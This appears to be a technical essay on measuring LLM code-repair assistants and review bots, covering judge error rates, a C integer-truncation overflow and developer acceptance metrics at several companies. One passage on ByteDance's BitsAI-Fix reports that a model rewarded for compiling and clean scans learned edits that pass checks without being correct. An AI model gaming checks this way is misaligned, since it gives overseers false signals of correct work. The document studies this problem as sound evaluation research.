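| EVIDENT | The three other models | 78 to 98 | 0 |

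Every model dismissed confirmed bugs when its verdict was final. Even with access to Eva's results, GPT-5.5 dismissed four confirmed bugs, three of them because it reasoned incorrectly about integers in C. EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs, but this result is somewhat uncertain because it is compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%, and 39 of the bugs came from two groups of drivers.

Accuracy is a bad guide here, because dismissing all 200 warnings would have scored 80% while missing every bug. EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 judged 71% of the warnings correctly, less than any other system using that model, but it was the only one of them to keep every warning that pointed to a real bug.

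One of the bugs shows how a wrong verdict can look convincing. In simplified form:

```c
int items[16];

if (value > 16)          // value is a 64-bit number supplied by the user
    return -EINVAL;
int n = value;           // keeps only the lowest 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];
```

The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check that seems to guarantee `n` is at most 16. Its lowest 32 bits are the number 17, so the loop writes past the end of the array. This is the vulnerability that manual review missed. An earlier LLM filter had also overlooked it, so a second opinion doesn't always catch a model's mistake.

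### How a judge's errors reach the score

Suppose that a model judges fixes instead of violations, and that it approves 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If q is the true fix precision, the model will report

0.95·q + 0.30·(1 − q).

An assistant with a true precision of 85% scores 85%, because the judge's two kinds of error happen to cancel. An assistant with a true precision of 60% scores 69%. A lenient judge therefore overrates the worse assistant, which here shrinks the gap between the two from 25 points to 16.

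If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct the distortion by solving for q. For the second assistant, q = (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.60. The small human sample is still necessary because the error rates have to come from fixes that people have labelled. The model's labels can make the estimate more precise, provided the judge is about as reliable on the remaining fixes as on the ones people checked.

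Wrong labels for violations distort estimates of alert precision in the same way. In the Tencent data, 24% of the alarms were real. The published error rates imply that labels from Claude Opus 4 with a basic prompt would have put the share at 76%. With the best method, the same model's labels would have put it at 26%, because the roughly 13 real bugs it missed partly offset the roughly 20 false alarms it accepted. Those labels would be adequate for estimating the overall share, but not for deciding which violations an assistant should have repaired.

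Bugs missed in labelling can also inflate recall. If an assistant repairs 20 of the 40 driver bugs, its recall is 50%. BugLens with GPT-5.5 would label only 26 of the 40 as real, and if all 20 repaired bugs are among those 26, the measured recall is 77%. This is a worst case, but an error in this direction is plausible, since bugs that are hard to recognise are often hard to repair.

The correction fails if the judge and the assistant make the same mistakes. Joos and colleagues attribute 11 of CodeCureAgent's 24 wrong verdicts in the inspected sample to the model ignoring available evidence, and another 11 to poor documentation or missing context. A similar model acting as judge could easily repeat these mistakes. If it approved all 19 wrong suppressions, suppressions would score 100% instead of 81%. A judge that sees the analyzer's clean report after the edit may also defer to it. *Trusting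 the Tool* notes that evaluations of systems combining a model with a tool don't isolate how the model treats wrong evidence.

It is safer to rely on evidence that a program can check than on a second opinion. Klieber and colleagues also asked a model to write programs that would trigger each reported flaw, and a validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm. A program that passes the check is therefore strong evidence that the flaw is real, but the lack of one doesn't show that the warning is a false alarm.

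Evaluators can also test a judge on findings they already know to be true or false. Kwon took true findings from a code review and altered each one slightly, for example by moving it to another place in the code or changing a number. The judge, a local Qwen model, rejected all 12 altered findings and accepted 11 of 12 genuine ones. With only 12 altered findings, the true miss rate could be as high as 25%, but the test would have exposed a judge that approves everything. Human scorers need the same kind of control. Kwon's first results came from hand scoring that counted findings in four runs with no output.

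## What developers accept, dismiss and ignore

Developers usually know the code better than hired reviewers do, and they merge or reject suggested fixes as part of their ordinary work. Evaluators can therefore collect far more judgements from a deployed assistant than they could pay reviewers to make. But deciding what to do with a fix is different from judging whether the violation was real and the edit correct.

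A developer who receives a correct report with a correct fix may never open it, think it belongs in a separate pull request, agree but have a release to finish, or write the repair by hand. A log that records only clicks on an "accept" button looks the same in all four cases. Developers also accept bad fixes. The plexus-utils project, for example, added a flawed path check in 2016 and kept it for more than nine years.

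*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) shows how far acceptance can fall below precision. The researchers searched GitHub for a vulnerability that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. They exploited 1,756 cases automatically and sent 433 pull requests to the affected projects. Maintainers accepted 46, closed 24 and did neither with about 360. They therefore accepted 11% of the requests sent, or 66% of those they decided on. Few of the 360 were probably false positives, since the researchers tried an exploit first. Some of the projects may no longer have had an active maintainer. Not all of the 24 closures count against the reports either. In four cases the maintainer wrote a different patch for the same problem, and in two the maintainer explained that the code never ran in production.

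### Amazon's fix rate

Luo and colleagues studied how developers at Amazon responded to CodeGuru Reviewer, an analyzer that comments on changed lines during code review. CodeGuru scans each new revision a developer uploads and comments again. A rule counts as fixed in a review if CodeGuru reported it on some revision but not on the final one, which the developer merged. The fix rate is the share of reviews with a report in which the rule was fixed. If a developer clears four of five reports under the same rule, the rule counts as not fixed, because Amazon's internal interface didn't allow a finer count.

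This is still a before-and-after violation count, except that a developer chose the edits. Deleting the code or suppressing the report can count as a fix.

The fix rate is also higher for rules that are easy to follow. Hardcoded passwords have almost no legitimate use and are easy to remove, so rules against them have high fix rates. Rules about weak cryptography have much lower fix rates, since developers may have to put off the change. A team that dropped every rule with a low fix rate could end up with an analyzer that misses weak encryption.

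### What developers do the next time

A developer who can't change the algorithm in one project may still choose a better one in the next. The fix rate counts the first project as a failure and leaves out the second, which has no report to fix. To capture the better choice, Luo and colleagues counted what they call true negatives, which are code changes that use the functions a rule covers without triggering it. These changes may still contain problems that the analyzer doesn't detect.

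Luo and colleagues followed developers for up to 12 months after the first report under one of five rules, all of which Amazon was still testing internally. They sorted developers with at least three relevant reviews into three groups. "Proactive" developers wrote compliant code from the start in more than half of their later reviews. "Reactive" developers reached more than half only if reviews where they fixed a report also counted. They called the rest "random".

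| What the rule reports | Developers | Recommendations | Positive share of feedback | "Random" developers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1: file streams that the program never closes | 246 | 1,106 | 85% | 19% |
| R2: unhandled failures in batches of queue messages | 252 | 899 | 82% | 46% |
| R3: unhandled failures in batches of database operations | 509 | 1,852 | 75% | 28% |
| R4: writes to cloud storage without checking who owns it | 1,192 | 5,086 | 62% | 81% |
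| R5: web request handlers that don't say which request types they accept | 317 | 1,067 | 90% | 38% |

The results for R1 show how the fix rate can fall even as a smaller share of developers merge violations. Of the 246 developers who got a report, 142 (58%) fixed the violation in the same review. Only 62 of the 246 later changed code relevant to the rule. Of those, 48 wrote compliant code, four got a report and fixed the violation, and ten got a report and merged the code anyway. The fix rate fell from 58% to 29% (four of 14), while the share of developers who merged a violation fell from 42% to 16%.

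Luo and colleagues found that the fix rate for all five rules soon fell to around 20% and stayed there, which made it useless for telling good rules from bad. Their explanation is that developers who agree with a rule learn it and stop triggering it, so the remaining reports go increasingly to people who disagree. But the 20% appears to be a share of all relevant reviews, including the compliant ones, so part of the fall comes from more reviews complying and fewer needing a fix.

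Written feedback has the same bias. Developers responded similarly to R2 and R3, often commenting that the program handled errors elsewhere or was only an experiment. Yet 46% of developers were in the random group for R2 and only 28% for R3, perhaps because people take lost database records more seriously than lost messages. Developers who had learned R3 stopped getting reports about it, so they had nothing further to comment on. The feedback is also sparse, at about one response for every seven recommendations, and the language model that sorted the comments into positive and negative was just over 80% accurate.

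R4 did worst on both measures, but this doesn't mean 81% of its reports were wrong. When another service supplies the storage location, the developer may not know the owner and so can't follow the advice.

Learning may not explain all of the improvement after a first report. Every developer enters the data at a review that contained a violation, so their next review would probably look better even if they had learned nothing from the report. Luo and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who never saw the reports, and they don't present any of the results as statistically significant.

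The true-negative rate would also have to be interpreted differently if an LLM repaired each violation before the merge. A developer could then rely on the assistant indefinitely, with a high fix rate and few true negatives, and still merge clean code.

### The same analyzer with two fix rates

Google used to count a report as an effective false positive if the developer took no action. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that collected developers' reactions. The system posted findings from about 30 analyzers as comments in code review. On an average day it produced 93,000 findings. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 of them, and 48 received a "Not useful" click.

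Of these reactions, 94% were positive, but fewer than 1% of the findings got a reaction of either kind. Neither figure is a usable estimate of precision. Tricorder usually didn't display findings on unchanged lines, which made up most of the 93,000, and Google couldn't measure how many of the others anyone had read. Many developers also fixed problems in their own editors before a reviewer looked at the code, and anyone who disagreed with a finding could ignore it.

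For each analyzer, Google divided clicks on "Not useful" by all clicks on "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix". An analyzer that reached 10% went on probation, and Google might switch it off above 25%. Sadowski and colleagues call the clicks a good signal of annoyance, a reasonable claim that can be made without knowing whether the findings were correct.

Facebook had a more dramatic result with its analyzer Infer, whose fix rate rose from about 20% offline to over 70% at review time, according to Luo and colleagues. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the company's own 2019 account, puts the offline fix rate near zero. Infer first ran overnight on the whole Android app, and the team assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, but almost nobody did. The "less than 20%" in that account is the team's estimate of the false-positive rate.

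Facebook then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its estimated false-positive rate had not changed. Developers explained that an overnight report forced them to drop their current work and recall other code, and that it often reached someone who had nothing to do with the problem. If Facebook had counted every report that developers didn't act on as a false positive, it would have concluded from the overnight trial that almost every report was wrong.

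The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the overnight run covered old code while the review comments covered only newly introduced issues. A repair assistant that works through a backlog of old violations may likewise get a much lower acceptance rate than one that comments on new code, even if its fixes are equally good.

### What deployed repair assistants report

Copilot Autofix is probably the best-known deployed assistant of this kind, and GitHub gives its customers a dashboard with an acceptance measure. According to GitHub's *CodeQL pull request alert metrics*, this measure divides the number of alerts fixed with an accepted suggestion by the number of suggestions available. It covers only merged pull requests, so it excludes suggestions on changes that developers abandon. The dashboard separately counts alerts that developers left unresolved when merging, or dismissed as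 false positives or acceptable risks.

A second graph gives the percentage of alerts that developers resolved with a suggestion "available". That wording includes alerts that developers fixed by hand while ignoring the suggestion, so the percentage isn't an acceptance rate.

GitHub reports that Autofix fixed more than 460,000 alerts in 2025, but doesn't give the number of suggestions shown or dismissed, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated. Those fixes took 0.66 hours on average, compared with 1.29 hours for alerts fixed without Autofix. The comparison is hard to interpret because Autofix supports only some CodeQL queries, and the alerts it can handle may be easier to fix. In the same announcement, GitHub reports over 80% positive feedback in a test of a newer, AI-based detector that processed 170,000 findings, but doesn't say how many of them received feedback; for comparison, Google's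 94% came from fewer than 1% of findings.

Even a customer's own acceptance rate can change with no change in developers' behaviour, because GitHub has revised both halves of the fraction:

- GitHub's *Copilot Autofix is available for more code scanning alerts* (2025) announced wider coverage, which raised the number of alerts with a suggestion by 8%.
- GitHub's *More accurate Copilot Autofix usage metrics on security overview* (2025) changed how the dashboard calculates how much of a suggestion a developer used, and GitHub recalculated past figures.
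- GitHub's *CodeQL pull requests insights on security overview now cover all protected branches* (2026) added pull requests outside the default branch, again changing past figures.

The acceptance rate for the newer agentic version will need its own denominator. GitHub starts that agent when someone assigns it an alert, so a person has often already decided the alert deserves attention. A rate calculated over the agent's pull requests would leave out the alerts nobody assigned. It would also leave out failed attempts, because the agent rescans each fix before opening a pull request.

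ByteDance has a closer equivalent to the AMD system. *BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that repairs violations of coding rules, reruns the analyzer and shows the fixes that pass in a pull request for developers to accept, reject or modify. The paper reports more than 12,000 resolved violations, over 5,000 engineers supported and a "remediation accuracy" of about 85%. These headline figures don't include how many suggestions developers saw or rejected.

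ByteDance first measured acceptance by clicks on an "Adopt" button, which missed many fixes because developers often made the repair in their own editors. The company now compares the code that developers commit with the suggested edit for similarity in text and meaning. This should recover many missed acceptances, but it can also count false ones. For example, almost everyone fixes an unused import by deleting the same line, whether or not they read the suggestion.

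Li and colleagues also use the committed code to train their model. Early in training, a fix received 0.3 points for compiling and another 0.7 if the analyzer no longer reported the violation. They write that a model trained this way tends to produce edits that pass these checks rather than correct ones. Once they had data from developers, they awarded the 0.7 points according to how closely a fix matched what a developer had committed. A close match is better evidence of a correct fix than a clean scan, though the model will also learn from any mistakes those developers made.

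Papers on other deployed systems report clearer rates, but for different work. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) covers an agent at Meta that repairs failing tests. Over three months, the agent published nearly 1,600 changes, and engineers accepted and merged 25.5% of them. Automated tests and an LLM judge had already filtered out weaker attempts, so the share of all attempts that succeeded was lower. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) reports correctness instead, for a similar agent at Google. Three experienced developers judged 131 of 195 suggested fixes correct, or 67%. The two figures come from different companies and can't be compared directly, but a reader could easily confuse the acceptance rate with the correctness rate.

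*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 closed public pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Maintainers had merged 57% of them, mostly without giving a reason. When the researchers reran rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear, so many of those rejections were probably justified. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 86.6% of security-related pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 58.6% of those from Claude Code. However, security-related requests made up only 1.3% of Codex's closed pull requests, compared with 14.6% of Claude Code's, so Codex may have attempted narrower and easier fixes.

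| System | Published figure | Denominator | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Autofix | More than 460,000 alerts fixed in 2025 | None given | Suggestions ignored or dismissed |
| BitsAI-Fix | More than 12,000 violations resolved | None given with the total | Suggestions ignored or rejected |
| Meta's test-repair agent | 25.5% accepted and merged | Nearly 1,600 published changes | Attempts that the filters rejected |
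| Coding agents, performance fixes | 57% merged | 1,105 closed pull requests | Requests still open |
| Codex, security changes | 86.6% merged | Closed security pull requests | Requests still open |
| Claude Code, security changes | 58.6% merged | Closed security pull requests | Requests still open |

None of these figures is a dismissal rate for fixes to analyzer violations. The published results for the two systems that repair such violations are totals, and the proper rates come from systems that repair something else.

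### Half a million reviews

The largest study of developers' responses concerns code-review bots, which look for problems in a pull request without necessarily starting from an analyzer's report. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, reported on 18 such tools. Every day their system collects public pull requests that a bot has reviewed. For each merged one, a language model does three things:

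1. It lists the bot's suggestions.
2. It lists the problems that the developer addressed after the review.
3. It matches the two lists.

Suppose the bot makes five suggestions and the developer then addresses four problems, three of which the bot had raised. Precision is 3/5 because the developer acted on three of the five suggestions. Recall is 3/4 because the bot had raised three of the four problems the developer addressed. Recall doesn't count problems that nobody addressed.

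Most pull requests can't be scored this way. Of 518,000 merged pull requests, 60.8% had no commit after the bot's review, 75.3% had no human comment, and more than half had neither a later commit nor a human comment. In those cases, the developer may have read the review and disagreed, or may never have read it. Zhang and colleagues treat these cases as missing data. They require at least one later human comment or commit, exclude pull requests opened by bots, and limit how many can come from one author in one repository, which leaves about 41% of the data.

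Precision averages about 60% on pull requests that received a human response. It would be roughly 30% if every pull request without a response counted as a rejection. Counting them that way would lower precision more for some tools than others, since the share of pull requests with any human response ranges from about 32% to 61% across tools. Tools with low shares tend to run inside automated pipelines, where few people are reading.

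Two checks by human experts support the measure. In a sample of 125 suggestions, the experts gave a definite answer on 111 and agreed with the model's matching on 95 of those. In another sample of 150 comments, they judged whether the bot had found a real issue, without knowing how the developer had responded. They judged 61% of the comments real but rated only 24% simply "accurate". The rest of the real ones got a lower rating because a later commit had already fixed the problem. Across 11 tools, those with more accurate comments also tended to have higher precision when measured by developers' actions, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This correlation doesn't show that developers acted on the same comments the experts judged real.

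### Which rankings agree

Zhang and colleagues also tested the tools offline, on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. Eleven tools appear in both tests, so their results can show whether the offline ranking predicts the one based on developers' behaviour.

| Measure | Rank correlation, online and offline | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.019 |
| Recall | 0.53 | 0.096 |
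| F1 | −0.05 | 0.873 |

The tools' offline and online rankings agree fairly well on precision, may or may not agree on recall, and are unrelated on F1. F1 combines precision and recall but depends more on whichever is lower. Online, precision is about 1.5 times recall because developers fix selectively, so F1 mostly follows recall. Offline, precision is lower than recall and has more influence. Tools that are strong on one measure are often weak on the other, so the two F1 rankings diverge.

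This trade-off is the main reason not to rely on an offline test that reports only recall. Among the 11 tools evaluated online, CodeRabbit has the highest recall (49.9%) and the lowest precision (55.4%), so an evaluator who looked only at recall would choose the tool whose suggestions developers most often left unaddressed. Greptile has the second-highest precision (72.8%) but ranks seventh on recall. Cubic ranks first on precision and third on recall, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but recall alone doesn't identify the tools that avoid it.

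Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-BENCH*, found the same tension when they prompted an agent to look again for bugs it had missed, which made its reviews noisier. They propose reporting the ratio of useful comments to useless ones. An agent that finds 50 bugs with 20 useless comments would score 2.5, and one that finds the same 50 with 200 would score 0.25, despite identical recall.

The evidence for this warning comes from only 11 tools, and the 95% interval for the precision correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.94. Recall's correlation of 0.53 is well within that interval, so the data don't establish that precision rankings carry over better than recall rankings. The expert list was also incomplete. It omitted 41 concerns, each raised independently by at least three tools, and raising one of them lowered a tool's precision.

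The authors also have competing interests. Most work at Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work at Greptile and Augment, whose tools it ranks. The offline list builds partly on data from those two companies, although Zhang and colleagues audited and revised it.

A repair assistant usually works from a fixed list of violations, whereas a review bot chooses what to comment on. Two repair assistants tested on the same code have the same violations to remove, so their recall proxies are easier to compare than the recall of two review bots. But a repair assistant can still gain recall by editing code that needed no repair, and developers may react to those edits much as they do to useless comments.

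Offline scores seem more reliable for tracking one tool over time than for ranking competing tools. Zhang and colleagues detected eight sudden shifts in tools' online F1 scores, five of which matched updates vendors had announced. They had offline results from before and after five of the eight shifts, and in all five the offline F1 moved in the same direction as the online F1. An offline score may therefore help an evaluator detect that a new version of a tool has improved.

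### What a team would have to log

AMD's only figures on acceptance came from a survey of eight developers, who estimated their own behaviour. To measure dismissals properly, a team would have to record each of these events and link them to the same violation:

| Event | What to store | What this distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| The analyzer reports a violation | Rule, code, analyzer version and an identifier that survives later edits | New violations from old ones |
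| The assistant produces a fix, withholds one or fails | The full edit, or the reason there is none | Better fixes from fewer attempts |
| A developer opens the suggestion | Time, and whether the person is the author or a reviewer | Ignored suggestions from unseen ones |
| The developer applies, changes or dismisses the fix | The edit as applied, or the reason for dismissal | Wrong fixes from unwanted ones |
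| The developer dismisses, suppresses or postpones the violation | The reason, and a link to any later task | False positives from real problems left for later |
| The pull request merges or closes | The final code and its remaining violations | Repairs by hand from no repair |
| Someone reverts or corrects the code later | The change, over a fixed period such as 90 days | Good accepted fixes from bad ones |

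A log needs to record rejected fixes separately from rejected alerts, because a developer may agree that the code is faulty and still dislike the edit. GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests* describes a separate button for dismissing each. Dismissing an alert requires a reason and allows a comment, which a team can retrieve later. The instructions for dismissing a suggested fix mention only a click, so a team would probably have to ask the developer what was wrong with it.

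Here is how the results might look for an invented assistant that posts 1,000 suggestions:

| Outcome | Suggestions |
|---|---:|
| Opened and applied | 270 |
| Opened and dismissed, because the violation was false | 30 |
| Opened and dismissed, because the fix was wrong | 40 |
| Opened and dismissed, because the developer had no time | 20 |
| Opened, with no further action | 240 |
| Never opened | 400 |

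Developers accept 27% of the suggestions posted, which is 45% of those they open and 75% of those on which they make an explicit decision. They dismiss 9%, 15% and 25% of the same groups. A team that publishes any of these rates therefore has to state the denominator.

None of them measures fix precision, because some of the 270 applied fixes may be wrong and many of the 640 that got no decision may be right. To measure it, a reviewer would have to judge a random sample from each row, including the suggestions that nobody opened.
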